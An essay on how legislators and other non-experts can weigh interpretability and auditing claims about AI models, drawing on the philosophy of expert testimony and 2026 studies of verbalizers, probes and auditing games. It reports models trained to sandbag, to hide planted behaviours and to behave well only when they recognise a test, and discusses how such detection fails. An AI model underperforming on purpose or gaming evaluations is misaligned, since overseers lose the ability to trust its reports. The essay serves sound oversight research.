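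Findings can also change with small changes to the input. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tried to locate the layers where Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, determines how binding a policy statement is. The method, called patching, copies activations from a run on an intact text into a run on a corrupted one and measures how much of the correct answer's lead returns. Layers 7 and 8 passed the test. When the answer options were reordered, layer 10 also passed. When the prompt was framed differently, no layer did, so a report that the model does this at layer 7 would have been true only under the first framing. Earlier work that Korznikov and colleagues cite also found that sparse autoencoders, another interpretability tool, are highly sensitive to their settings and random starting values. Two careful teams could therefore find different components in the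 same model.

### What verbalizers have changed

Much of the work in 2026 concerns verbalizers, and the results are better but uneven. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes tests on models fine-tuned on narrow, harmful material such as bad medical advice. Verbalizers scored well above black-box questioning. A simpler method, which compares activations before and after fine-tuning, scored even higher on average and needed no training. However, it requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, which an outside auditor may not have.

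Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give the clearest evidence that verbalizers extract real information. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer, using 32 different wordings of the question. With nearly every wording, the model answered more accurately from a verbalizer's description of its activations than from the document itself. The activations therefore contained information that was missing from the model's direct answers. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so verbalizers may add less information of this kind on more capable models.

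Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether a verbalizer could detect if a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither their improvements to the method nor training beyond step 100 of 500 helped. On mathematical reasoning and dating books, longer training made the verbalizer worse even as its reconstruction score kept rising. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites similar results for implanted behaviours.

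Training directly for accuracy can work, within limits. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims and penalized false ones in a short final phase of training, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedging, so they were hard to refute but of little use to an auditor.

It is also unclear whether a verbalizer reads the activation at all. The usual objection, according to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is that the verbalizer could be inferring the nearby text and rewriting it. One way to test this is to train a model to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. A verbalizer that names the word cannot have copied it from the text, but it might have guessed it from the hints, so the test only weakens the objection.

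### From planted properties to natural ones

Nearly all of these figures come from deliberately altered models. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a short function, randomNum(max, min), and got its range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The parameter names had misled it: after the researchers renamed them a and b, it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. An automated system collected thousands of investigations like this, each with edits to the prompt that did or did not change the behaviour.

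The researchers then gave another AI model a transcript and a proposed edit and asked whether the edit would make a difference. Some predictors could also consult an activation oracle, a verbalizer or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools led to better predictions than the transcript alone. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings, but this did not change the result. The tools' readings influenced the predictions, but they misled the predictor often enough to cancel the gains. The readings usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but a grader found a statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference.

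This is the most relevant negative result for ordinary models, though it covers only part of what people want from interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering because a predictor that could intervene on the model could come close to running the experiment. A transcript may also contain most of the information needed to predict the effect of a prompt edit, but a hidden motive would by definition be hard to see in one.

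Planted properties are probably easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. A tendency that develops throughout training may be spread more widely. Investigators looking for a planted property also know that it exists and can be described in a sentence, while a real model's faults may not match any description an investigator would think of.

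But accidental faults may in some ways be easier to find, because the builders of these games train their models to resist discovery. Taylor and colleagues note that their models could underperform without reasoning about it in writing, because the red team had trained the behaviour in directly. A model that developed sandbagging on its own might reveal it in its written reasoning. It might also adapt to whatever its investigators tried, which would make it harder to catch.

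In AuditBench, success depended heavily on the type of model tested. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type and 22.2% on the hardest, with the same base model and the same 14 behaviours. The best tool reached 86.6% on the easiest type, while on the hardest no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A company could truthfully write that its auditing method finds hidden behaviours 87% of the time, even though that figure could be useless for judging the model it was about to release. A cautious reader would use the figure for the hardest type, but even that can't be treated as a lower limit, because nobody knows whether a natural fault would be harder to find than any of the planted ones.

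### What experts dispute

Most of the disagreement among researchers is about which results should count, and they do not divide neatly into believers and sceptics. Subhash Kantamneni, for example, was a lead author of the critical study of sparse autoencoders, then of the paper that introduced Anthropic's verbalizer, and then a co-author of the study in which that verbalizer gave no benefit on natural behaviour.

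Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hold that verbalizers can identify test awareness that a model does not mention, and are especially well suited to auditing. In one example from ordinary training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Accepting this result doesn't require trusting the verbalizer, because the faulty data exists. Anthropic says its general practice is to look for recurring themes and try to corroborate them by other methods before fully trusting them.

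Smith and colleagues, like Karvonen and colleagues, instead judge a tool by whether it outperforms, on average, alternatives that need fewer resources. Success stories can't establish this, because no one publishes a count of the leads that failed. Korznikov and colleagues go further and doubt that the standard tests can show whether a sparse autoencoder has found anything. By contrast, Bazzani and Mossing treat many of the verbalizer's faults as engineering problems and report progress on several. They acknowledge, however, that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

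Both standards are reasonable, but they suit different claims in a report. If a tool produces a lead and someone then confirms it independently, it hardly matters how many other leads were wrong. The legislator's "found no evidence" sentence has no lead to confirm, so its value depends almost entirely on how often the method would have found such recognition if it were there. Nobody has measured that rate for models in actual use.

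## What a non-expert can use to judge an interpretability report

A legislator who reads that a company "found no evidence" of test recognition cannot look up how often the company's probes would have missed it, but she can look for signs that the people making the claim are in a position to know. Goldman compares someone like her to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each one's eyesight is. The legislator can usually find out who had access to the model's internals, which is like being at the scene, but not how sensitive the method is, which is like eyesight.

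Goldman asks what could replace the eye test when the witnesses are experts. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have for trusting one putative expert more than another:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by "meta-experts", people who assess the experts' competence, including the assessments behind degrees and other credentials
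- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

He wrote the list for a novice facing two experts who disagree. A reader of a system card often has only one expert, because few people outside the company have examined the model with the same access.

### Statements a novice can check

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the experts' field and the novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and she may be able to check them. He adds in a footnote that a statement can be esoteric because the novice does not understand it, or because she understands it but still cannot judge whether it is true.

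Activation verbalizers remove only the first of these obstacles. A lay reader can understand every word of a verbalizer's output about a "safety evaluation context" but still can't tell whether it is accurate. She may not notice this, whereas she would know that she didn't understand the formula for a probe.

A patient reader needs no training to ask what a percentage is a percentage of, or to notice that Anthropic's card describes its steering results differently in two passages. She can also see when a report omits the number of transcripts, a control, or the method's performance on models with a known property. These checks cannot establish that a finding is true. But if the company leaves out the denominator and the controls, experts cannot judge the finding from the report either, and she can reasonably count the omission against it.

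### Direct and indirect justification

An argument directly justifies a hearer in believing its conclusion when she is justified in believing its premises and in believing that they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks novices rarely get such justification from experts' arguments, because they can't assess most of the premises or how strongly the premises support the conclusion. The legislator can do slightly better, since she can see without training that finding nothing proves little unless the search was good.

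Indirect justification comes from the way the experts argue. If one expert replies to every piece of evidence her opponent offers, and the opponent never replies to hers, a novice who cannot assess the replies may still reasonably infer that she knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman puts less weight on quick, smooth answers, since a well-coached witness can also give them. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it.

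In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, Thomas Grundmann doubts that skill in debate is substantial evidence of expertise. A quack may debate as well as a real expert, and a novice would already have to be an expert to count only the good objections. That seems right about live debate. Written disputes are easier for a novice to judge because they last for years and people sometimes concede. For example, researchers admitted that promising results for sparse autoencoders had "initially tricked" them, a concession that anyone can understand.

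But those disputes are mostly about methods. When a company reports a finding about a closed model, outside critics can't make competing measurements, so non-experts seldom have a debate to follow.

### How readers handle internal evidence

Readers may not use the evidence well even when a report includes it. In the most direct test of this, the reader was an AI model. Yoo, whose patching results changed with the wording of the prompt, also gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 60 passages from laws and policy documents. The model had to write audit reports that identified the duties and risks in each passage and cited evidence for its claims.

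Yoo varied the evidence given to the auditor. One package contained sentences that a program had picked from the passage by keyword. Another contained the output of interpretability tools applied to Gemma 2 2B as it processed the passage, including labelled sparse-autoencoder components. A third combined the two. In a fourth, the control, Yoo used internal evidence from a different passage without telling the auditor. These four packages and six further variants produced 600 reports. Five human reviewers scored the 240 reports from the four main packages on a scale of 1 to 5, using briefs they had written without seeing the reports. Higher scores are better on every measure except misuse.

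| Evidence given to the auditor | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The auditor's reports would have misled a reader who took a long list of citations as a sign of care. The auditor cited 3.87 entries per report when it had only sentences from the passage, 10.13 when it had internal evidence, and 9.65 when that evidence came from the wrong passage. Its instructions were to cite an entry only if it directly supported a finding, yet it cited 93% of the available autoencoder entries when they came from the right passage and 96% when they came from the wrong one.

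Yoo stresses that 39 of the 60 reports with the wrong evidence scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. Because all 60 scored 5 for misuse, 39 is just the number of reports that got the passage mostly right, which they could do because the auditor always had the passage itself. These reports are still dangerous, because a reviewer who checked only whether the conclusions were sensible would have approved them, and only 3 of the 39 included a warning about weak evidence.

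This workshop paper used one small auditor and one even smaller target model, and a more capable auditor might have noticed the mismatch. Yoo did not measure how accurate the component labels were, so inaccurate labels may have contributed to the auditor's mistake. The combined package was about seven times the size of the sentences-only package, which makes its higher usefulness score hard to interpret. Yoo also did not test whether human auditors would make the same mistake.

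Studies of human readers mostly concern older tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted people's incomes from census data, along with charts of how much each input contributed to the predictions. They had introduced faults into the data. Four participants noticed that missing ages had been filled in with the average, and only one noticed that the same kind of employer appeared under three names. In these sessions and a survey of 197 data scientists, participants trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Participants leaned towards deploying models they had found suspicious, even when shown nonsensical explanations, though the more experienced ones did so less.

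According to MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020), many participants were happy to base deployment decisions on the charts while admitting they did not understand the mathematics. Harmanpreet Kaur told the magazine she was particularly surprised that people invented stories to justify oddities in the data. All the participants worked with machine learning, so a general background in the subject gives little protection against these mistakes.

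Numbers can impress people who don't understand them. In *The Who in Explainable AI* (2021), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues showed 96 students taking an AI course and 53 people with no AI background videos of three robots performing identical actions. One robot gave reasons in English, another announced each move, and the third displayed unlabelled numbers from its decision procedure. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, yet rated the robot that displayed them as more intelligent than the announcing robot. People without an AI background ranked the robot that displayed numbers below the announcing one on everything except intelligence, where they showed no clear preference. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) suggests that this group took their own failure to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot must be intelligent. Probe scores in an interpretability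 report could impress non-expert readers in the same way.

Short labels carry a different risk, because readers may fill in the explanation themselves. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), researchers interviewed people who had seen the words that helped a model spot fake reviews. Given only the words, participants made up their own explanations, which were often wrong. When the researchers supplied explanations, participants considered them carefully but tended to accept the ones that matched their own rules of thumb. The label on an autoencoder component is often just a word or two, so readers probably guess at its meaning in the same way.

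Later evidence on overtrust is less uniform. Kaur and colleagues (2024) cite several studies in which practitioners and lay users misused such tools or trusted them too much. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates eight science and mathematics problems that were too hard for them, with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. There were 25 people in each condition:

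| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated from their accuracy figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer was correct | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues call one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative, though in their data these explanations also raised the share of correct judgments from 53.8% to 58.3%. With only about 200 judgments per condition, that gain could easily be due to chance, as could the advantage of presenting arguments on both sides. If the pattern holds up, companies would help readers by printing the case against a finding next to the case for it.

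A fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) had a more encouraging result. Explanations did not make people rely on the AI too much, and participants often used the source documents to catch persuasive but misleading explanations. None of these studies asked people to judge findings about a language model's internals, and for a closed model, readers would have no source documents to check.

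### Agreement and credentials

Another specialist's agreement adds support for the company's claim only if she is more likely to agree when the company is right than when it is wrong. She might have run her own experiment, or looked hard for flaws in the company's reasoning before accepting it. Goldman gives the contrasting example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A listener who knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more from theirs, however many followers there are.

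Much of the apparent agreement about interpretability findings fails this test. A journalist who repeats the 29% figure for Mythos Preview adds no evidence for it, and neither does Apollo Research when it cites numbers from Anthropic's card. Researchers who try the same method on other models do add evidence, but it is about the method and only indirectly about Mythos Preview. Even they may share software, assumptions and co-authors with Anthropic's team. Goldman points out that people in the same field are often influenced by the same third parties, so he does not think a novice should assume independence by default.

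He treats credentials as another form of agreement. Examiners award a degree when they think the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental, so a bias shared by the whole field will carry over into its credentials. A doctorate in machine learning is also too general to show that a particular probe works, though it is evidence that its holder could train a good one. Grundmann adds that degrees and awards mainly reflect past expertise, and that referees may accept a paper as important and well argued without believing its conclusion.

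American courts face a similar problem when they decide which scientific testimony a jury may hear. Goldman explains that from 1923 to 1993, the test was whether the method had gained "general acceptance" in its field. The Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision made acceptance one of several considerations, along with peer review and publication. Today, simple probes would probably come closer to general acceptance than sparse autoencoders.

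Grundmann thinks widespread agreement among experts is an excellent sign of truth, but that telling laypeople to rely on it is circular, because they must first know who the experts are. He proposes that they trust science as an institution to select competent members. That trust depends on science being open to different views, competitive and self-critical, and laypeople should withdraw it when they learn that a field is breaking its own rules. Published interpretability research seems to meet these conditions fairly well, judging by how often researchers report results that count against their own tools. A company's analysis of its closed model meets them only partly. Its staff may come from the same research community, but no competitor can try to refute that particular result.

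### Who gains from the finding

A novice with no other evidence should trust an expert who has no reason to mislead over one who does. Goldman stresses that interests can distort an expert's judgment even when the expert isn't lying. His example is a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues reviewed economic analyses of new cancer drugs. They found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

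The companies may have sponsored analyses only of drugs they expected to do well, chosen favourable assumptions, or left bad results unpublished. For non-publication alone to explain the gap, they would have had to withhold about nine in ten of their unfavourable analyses, assuming their analyses originally came out unfavourable as often as the others. A mixture of causes seems more likely. AI developers have the same opportunities, since they choose which properties to look for, which layer and threshold to use, and what to include in the system card.

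A developer wants customers and regulators to believe that its model is safe enough to use, so it is convenient for it to report that it "found no evidence". Anthropic's 29% figure is less convenient, which is a reason to trust it somewhat more. But a company with a reputation for caution may also gain from publishing an awkward finding, especially if it then says the problem is under control. The interpretability team also has a reason to report things that only its own tools could have found.

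Companies that sell interpretability tools, by contrast, benefit when customers believe that a tool reveals something real, whether the findings about the model are good or bad. This gives them an incentive to overstate the tool's sensitivity, which the reader cannot check. They also have little reason to publish a comparison with a simple probe that customers could build cheaply. Auditors may depend on developers for fees or access, which creates a conflict of interest.

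Goldman worries most about biases that affect a whole field, because the other experts a novice might consult will share them. Researchers competing for funds may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, particularly to outsiders. The record in interpretability is better than the worst form of this bias would predict. Google DeepMind's team and Subhash Kantamneni both published results that counted against tools they had worked on, though readers cannot tell how many similar results went unpublished.

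A researcher's interests are among the easier things for a novice to find out. They give the novice a reason to discount a claim but no way to judge how much to discount it, and a researcher with no stake in the result can still train a bad probe. A comparison like Friedberg's might help to estimate the discount, but it would need a reasonable number of independently funded studies of the same models, which are hard to get while developers control access to the models.

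### Predictions that anyone can check

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can check some of that record without already knowing the right answers, because a claim that only experts can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check later. In 2000, for example, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, a novice can infer that this person has some special way of knowing, without learning what it is.

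The same reasoning applies to repairs. A customer who doesn't know how to fix a car can still see that it runs after the mechanic has worked on it. Luck is unlikely to explain the success when there were many ways to get it wrong. Experts who have proved themselves this way can then vouch for others they have trained or assessed.

Grundmann accepts the idea but thinks it applies narrowly. History, mathematics and philosophy are not predictive in this way, and many scientific predictions come true only in laboratories, where laypeople cannot make sense of the results. Some interpretability claims have this problem. For example, the public will never be able to see directly that a direction in a model's activations represents test awareness. Other claims can be turned into something a non-expert could check.

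One option is to predict behaviour. Specialists could examine a model's internals and publish, before anyone tries it, a claim that the model will make a certain mistake in one kind of conversation and stop making it if the user changes a particular detail. Karvonen and colleagues' case of the misleading parameter names has the right form, since anyone can count the errors before and after the change. But a correct prediction supports the internal analysis only if people could not have made it just as well without looking inside, and the tools in that study gave no such advantage. A fair contest therefore needs a rival forecaster who sees only the model's text. (Someone who always predicts that there will be no eclipse tomorrow will also have an excellent record.)

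The legislator's sentence is much harder to turn into a prediction. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a citizen who tries to expose this may just be giving it another test. The real check would come from ordinary use, where a failure might take years to appear or go unnoticed. Even a long period without an observed failure would not conclusively confirm a claim that something is absent.

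Another option is a steering demonstration, in which a specialist strengthens or weakens a direction in front of an audience. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in a verbalizer's text, a spectator would only have needed to tell odd numbers from even ones to follow the result. This resembles the car repair more than the eclipse. It shows that the specialist can influence the model, but it is weaker evidence that she has described the direction correctly. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have, and a committee watching would probably have been convinced. The demonstration would be stronger evidence if the specialist also tried random directions of the same size and let the audience choose the prompts.

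A test with planted properties suits Goldman's purpose best. Someone other than the investigators trains hidden properties into some models, leaves others alone, and keeps the list sealed until the investigators have committed to their answers. Anyone can then check the answers against the list. If the organisers use 20 models and decide by coin toss which ones to alter, an investigator who guesses at random will classify 15 or more correctly only about 2% of the time. Naming the hidden property by luck is harder, provided the rules allow one guess rather than the ten that Sheshadri and colleagues allowed. The test must include unaltered models, because otherwise an investigator who says every model was altered would get a perfect score.

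The audience still has to trust that the organisers kept the list secret and that the model acquired the planted properties. A novice can judge the first reasonably well, because it depends on ordinary honesty and record-keeping. Judging the second takes some expertise, although a demonstration of the planted behaviour after the envelope is opened would help.

Sometimes a finding leads to evidence that anyone can understand, such as the half-translated training data behind Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies. If a company publishes examples of such data, a non-expert can see what is wrong with them.

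A good track record also has to apply to the case at hand. Astronomers can use the same methods for the next eclipse because the sun and moon still move the same way. Investigators who find planted properties may still miss natural ones, and success on last year's model may not carry over to this year's. For a model about to be released, the most informative track record would come from the same investigators using the same tools on altered and unaltered copies of that model.

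## Whether interpretability solves the novice–expert problem or moves it

Even if a specialist had an excellent record of finding planted properties, the legislator would still be taking somebody's word for what is inside a model. Many people hope for more from interpretability, namely that it will let society check AI systems instead of trusting them. The relocation argument is a simple case against that hope:

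1. A layperson cannot tell from her own knowledge whether an AI system is safe to rely on.
2. Interpretability researchers offer their findings as a way to check.
3. She cannot tell from her own knowledge whether those findings are correct.
4. Someone who cannot check a claim herself has to rely on people who can.
5. So a layperson who accepts an interpretability finding is still relying on experts.

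The argument shows only that the novice still relies on experts. To show that interpretability gains her nothing, it would also need the premise that relying on these experts is no safer than relying on whatever she had before. Few people think second opinions are pointless, even though a patient who gets one still relies on a doctor.

The first premise is too broad. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, points out that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. People with new pacemakers check their pulse by hand at first and gradually learn to trust the device. A layperson can likewise learn a lot about an AI system by using it. But her experience could mislead her about a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, and interpretability researchers care most about such cases.

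The second premise accurately describes a common sales pitch. Shen quotes an editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* that calls opening up algorithms "a necessary first step" towards trust, and cites similar statements by Google and the American standards agency NIST. However, findings can also help people who never hear about them, and the relocation argument does not apply to those benefits. For example, Anthropic's researchers traced Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies to faulty training data. Anyone using a model trained on corrected data would benefit without having to believe anything about verbalizers.

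The third premise holds up better. A reader can notice a missing denominator or compare an investigator's answers with a sealed list, but she can't learn from either check whether a probe would have detected test recognition in the model about to go on sale. The fourth seems right too, although it is compatible with her having evidence about the people she relies on. The main dispute is over how good that evidence can be.

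### The case that nothing is gained

Suppose the legislator doubts a company's assurance that its model is safe, and the company replies that its interpretability team has looked inside the model and found nothing wrong. Any good reasons she had to distrust the first claim also apply to the second, since the company has the same interest in the answer. The second claim is also harder for her to check, because she can try the model herself but can't run the probe.

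It's also possible that nobody yet has the expertise the legislator needs. Goldman says an expert must have a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, not just know more about it than most people. Interpretability researchers clearly know far more than she does about probes. It's less clear that they know enough to say what a model intends, because a skilled team with weeks of white-box access misjudged most of the models in the sandbagging game. If they fall short of Goldman's threshold on this question, she has moved her trust to people who can't answer it either.

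The legislator wanted an alternative to a model's own account of itself, but she may still have to rely on a model, since verbalizers, and often their graders, are language models too. Shen calls doubts about whether an explanation is trustworthy "second-order trust problems". People can test verbalizers, but the legislator then has to rely on whoever designed and interpreted the tests.

A finding might even leave her worse off if it makes her more confident without making her more likely to be right. The data scientists who leaned towards deploying a suspicious model, even after seeing nonsensical explanations, show that this can happen to people with relevant training.

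This argument is persuasive when a developer reports on its own closed model, but weaker when other people can examine the model and the legislator can tell which of them to believe.

### Levy against Goldman and Anderson

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) argues that a novice cannot use Goldman's five kinds of evidence to find out whether she was trusting the right people in the first place, because doing so takes the expertise she lacks. He accepts that the five kinds of evidence are sensible and that people already use them.

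Agreement among specialists counts for more when they have reached their views independently. But scientists rightly depend on one another, and the right amount of dependence differs between fields and even between subfields, so an outsider can't tell healthy deference from groupthink. Levy warns that appealing to other experts risks "pushing the bump in the rug to a new place", since the novice must then decide whether they are experts, and the same problem arises with meta-experts. Conflicts of interest are no easier to assess, because each side in a long dispute accuses the other of having them.

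In Levy's view, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust its graduates, and someone who trusts a news channel will accept the experts it interviews, often based on a caption. This works well for people who start with reliable sources, but the same process leads people who start with unreliable sources to false beliefs, and using the criteria more carefully would not help them.

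Levy compares the novice to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who passes judgment on a question outside their own field. A specialist in viral evolution, for example, usually isn't competent to judge whether a lockdown does more good than harm. If trained scientists are unreliable outside their fields, Levy sees no reason to expect better from a novice who tries to settle a dispute between experts.

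Anderson (2011) is much more hopeful in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*. She argues that technical policies can be democratically legitimate even when ordinary citizens cannot assess the science behind them, provided citizens can reliably judge which scientists deserve trust and what those scientists agree on. Using global warming as her example, she contends that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily make both judgments. Levy describes part of her method as a hierarchy of expertise that rises from people with undergraduate degrees through those with doctorates to active researchers and winners of major grants.

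Anderson acknowledges that public opinion on global warming lags behind the scientific consensus. According to Levy, she blames influences that make people less disposed to use the criteria, and proposes more dialogue across partisan divides and exposure to a wider range of information. Levy thinks that most people who reject the consensus are already using the criteria as well as anyone could expect. They can also find impressive credentials on their own side. Frederick Seitz, who supported the climate sceptics, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

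Anderson's example is a poor guide to interpretability, even if she is right about the climate. Citizens can find a consensus on global warming because many scientists at different institutions have studied it. When one company examines its own closed model, citizens may learn from a web search that its researchers have doctorates, but they can't learn what other specialists concluded from the same activations, because no other specialists have seen them.

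Goldman takes a position between the two. He describes his own conclusion as "decidedly mixed" and places most of his hope in track records that novices can verify. Levy replies that if new brake pads work well, a driver has evidence that the mechanic can replace brake pads, but not good evidence that the old ones needed replacing. To judge that, the driver would need to know what many mechanics recommended for many comparable cars.

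The example applies closely to interpretability. A successful steering demonstration does not confirm the explanation behind it, just as new brake pads that work do not confirm the mechanic's diagnosis. When a company reports finding nothing wrong with a model, non-experts have no demonstration to judge, like a driver whose mechanic says the brakes are fine and repairs nothing.

Levy's other argument against track records is less convincing here. He thinks an easily understood record settles a dispute quickly, so the disputes that persist are those without one. If the criterion were useful, he writes, "we'd already have used it by now". That may be true of climate change, but interpretability is too young for the argument to work. The sandbagging game was too small to estimate error rates, so the lack of a decisive record is only weak evidence that one is impossible.

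Suppose someone runs a much larger test with a sealed list. Levy could fairly point out that the legislator still has to trust whoever kept the list. But she can judge a record-keeper's honesty better than she can judge a probe, so moving the problem would help her.

### What copying a model makes possible

Shen argues that an AI model, unlike a person, is effectively deterministic, meaning that the same input will produce the same output at any time and on any suitable computer. Many models choose their words partly at random, but a computer generates those random choices from a starting number called a seed, which researchers can treat as part of the input.

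Researchers can return a copy of a model to the same state as often as they like, change one word of the prompt or one direction in the activations, and compare the results. They can also save the activations and give them to someone else. A human expert can't repeat an interview under the same conditions, because she remembers the first one. Levy notes that scientific coauthors typically can't replicate one another's work and have to trust that their colleagues did it properly. But a colleague who has the weights, code and inputs can rerun an interpretability analysis, which should expose a made-up or miscalculated figure.

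Rerunning an analysis also repeats its mistakes. A badly trained probe will produce the same misleading score every time. Shen adds that a model becomes less predictable in practice when its users do not control its input, such as when it searches the live web during a task.

Finding errors of interpretation takes rivals who try different methods. Goldman borrows the term "calibration" from the philosopher Philip Kitcher to describe how scientists judge each other's authority. A scientist calibrates a colleague directly by comparing the colleague's claims with her own views on the subject, and indirectly by relying on the opinions of people she has already calibrated directly. The legislator can't calibrate an interpretability team directly, but a rival team can, as long as it can form its own view of the same model.

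Even mediocre rivals help if there are several of them. Suppose each has a 30% chance of noticing a particular error. If three work independently, at least one will notice it about 66% of the time, because the chance that all three miss it is 0.7³, or about 34%. If they all use the same flawed tool, the second and third may add almost nothing to the chance of catching the error.

Copying also makes analysis more economical. Patients learn nothing about one doctor from an examination of another, but everyone who uses a particular version of a model uses the same weights, so one expensive analysis can serve millions of people. A wrong analysis can also mislead all of them, and any analysis may stop applying once the developer changes the model.

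Trusting the people who do the analysis also differs from trusting the model. Shen regards AI as a tool without moral responsibility, so he thinks trust in it should depend on what it can do and how predictable it is, not on benevolence or integrity. He treats the case where a company with its own interests deploys the AI as a separate problem that includes trust between people. Integrity matters again when the legislator relies on a human analyst, who might lie to her but can lose a job, a contract or a reputation for doing so.

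Levy's own remedy relies on institutions of this kind. When societies grew too large and anonymous for buyers and sellers to know each other's reputations, governments, trade associations and stock exchanges developed substitutes. Levy thinks knowledge urgently needs similar institutions to make reliable sources more prominent and trusted than unreliable ones. A professional body that expelled interpretability auditors for misreporting results might be one. A legislator who had never heard of a particular auditor could then rely on the body's reputation, although the body would first need to discover the misreporting.

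Most of these advantages depend on who has access to the model:

| What could make a finding safer to rely on | Access it depends on |
|---|---|
| Someone reruns a test of the model's behaviour | Black-box access to the same version |
| Someone reruns a measurement of its internals | White-box access, or at least the saved activations |
| Rivals catch errors of interpretation | White-box access for people outside the original team |
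| One analysis serves many readers | None for the readers, who need only know which version it covers |
| Analysts fear sanctions or a loss of reputation | Enough access for somebody to discover their errors |

The extra premise in the relocation argument, that the new experts are no safer to rely on, is therefore close to true when a company reports on its own closed model, but much less plausible when several rival groups can examine the model. The legislator could benefit from their work without understanding it, by giving some weight to their failure to find a serious mistake. But she should do this only if they had the access to look for one and a reason to publish what they found.

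### Relying on behaviour instead

One way to avoid depending on access to internals is to judge a model by its behavior. Shen holds that the ability to run a model at will is necessary and sufficient for trusting it, while interpretability is neither. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, point out that people trust each other without inspecting each other's brains. We ask for reasons, test them with hypothetical cases and notice contradictions. They suggest treating AI systems in the same way, but acknowledge that a coherent system may still be trying to deceive.

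Vishwarupe and colleagues have a more political reason for putting behaviour first. They want outside bodies to be able to audit AI models independently. An audit centred on what a model represents internally could not begin without the laboratory's cooperation, whereas anyone with an ordinary account and enough money for queries can study behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues also argue that safety claims are about what a model does, whatever it represents internally.

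The proposed audit protocol TRACE is meant to estimate the evaluation differential, the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. The auditor first writes down the exact safety claim and decides how to score the behaviour. She then gives the model the same tasks in settings that look like tests and in settings that resemble ordinary use. Independent raters try to tell the two kinds of setting apart without being told which is which. If they do no better than chance, the comparison is weaker, although the model may still notice differences that people miss. Next, the auditor compares the scores and removes suspicious cues one at a time to see which matter. Finally, she limits the safety claim to what the results support.

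The comparison is essential because an average over both settings can hide the difference between them. A model that always behaves well in tests and never in ordinary use scores 50% on an equal mix of the two, and so does a model that behaves well half the time in each. The gap between tests and ordinary use is 100 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second. Vishwarupe and colleagues use essentially this example to prove that no average score can reveal the gap, however many runs it includes.

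This approach reduces dependence on the laboratory, but auditors and readers still have to rely on testimony. Someone has to describe ordinary use, and developers hold most of the records. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this the central governance question, and warn that if the developer alone decides, the audit will reproduce the imbalance of information it was meant to correct. They suggest that auditors try several versions of ordinary use and let others contest them. Auditors also need to know that the developer has not silently updated the model during the audit, and readers have to trust whoever scored the answers.

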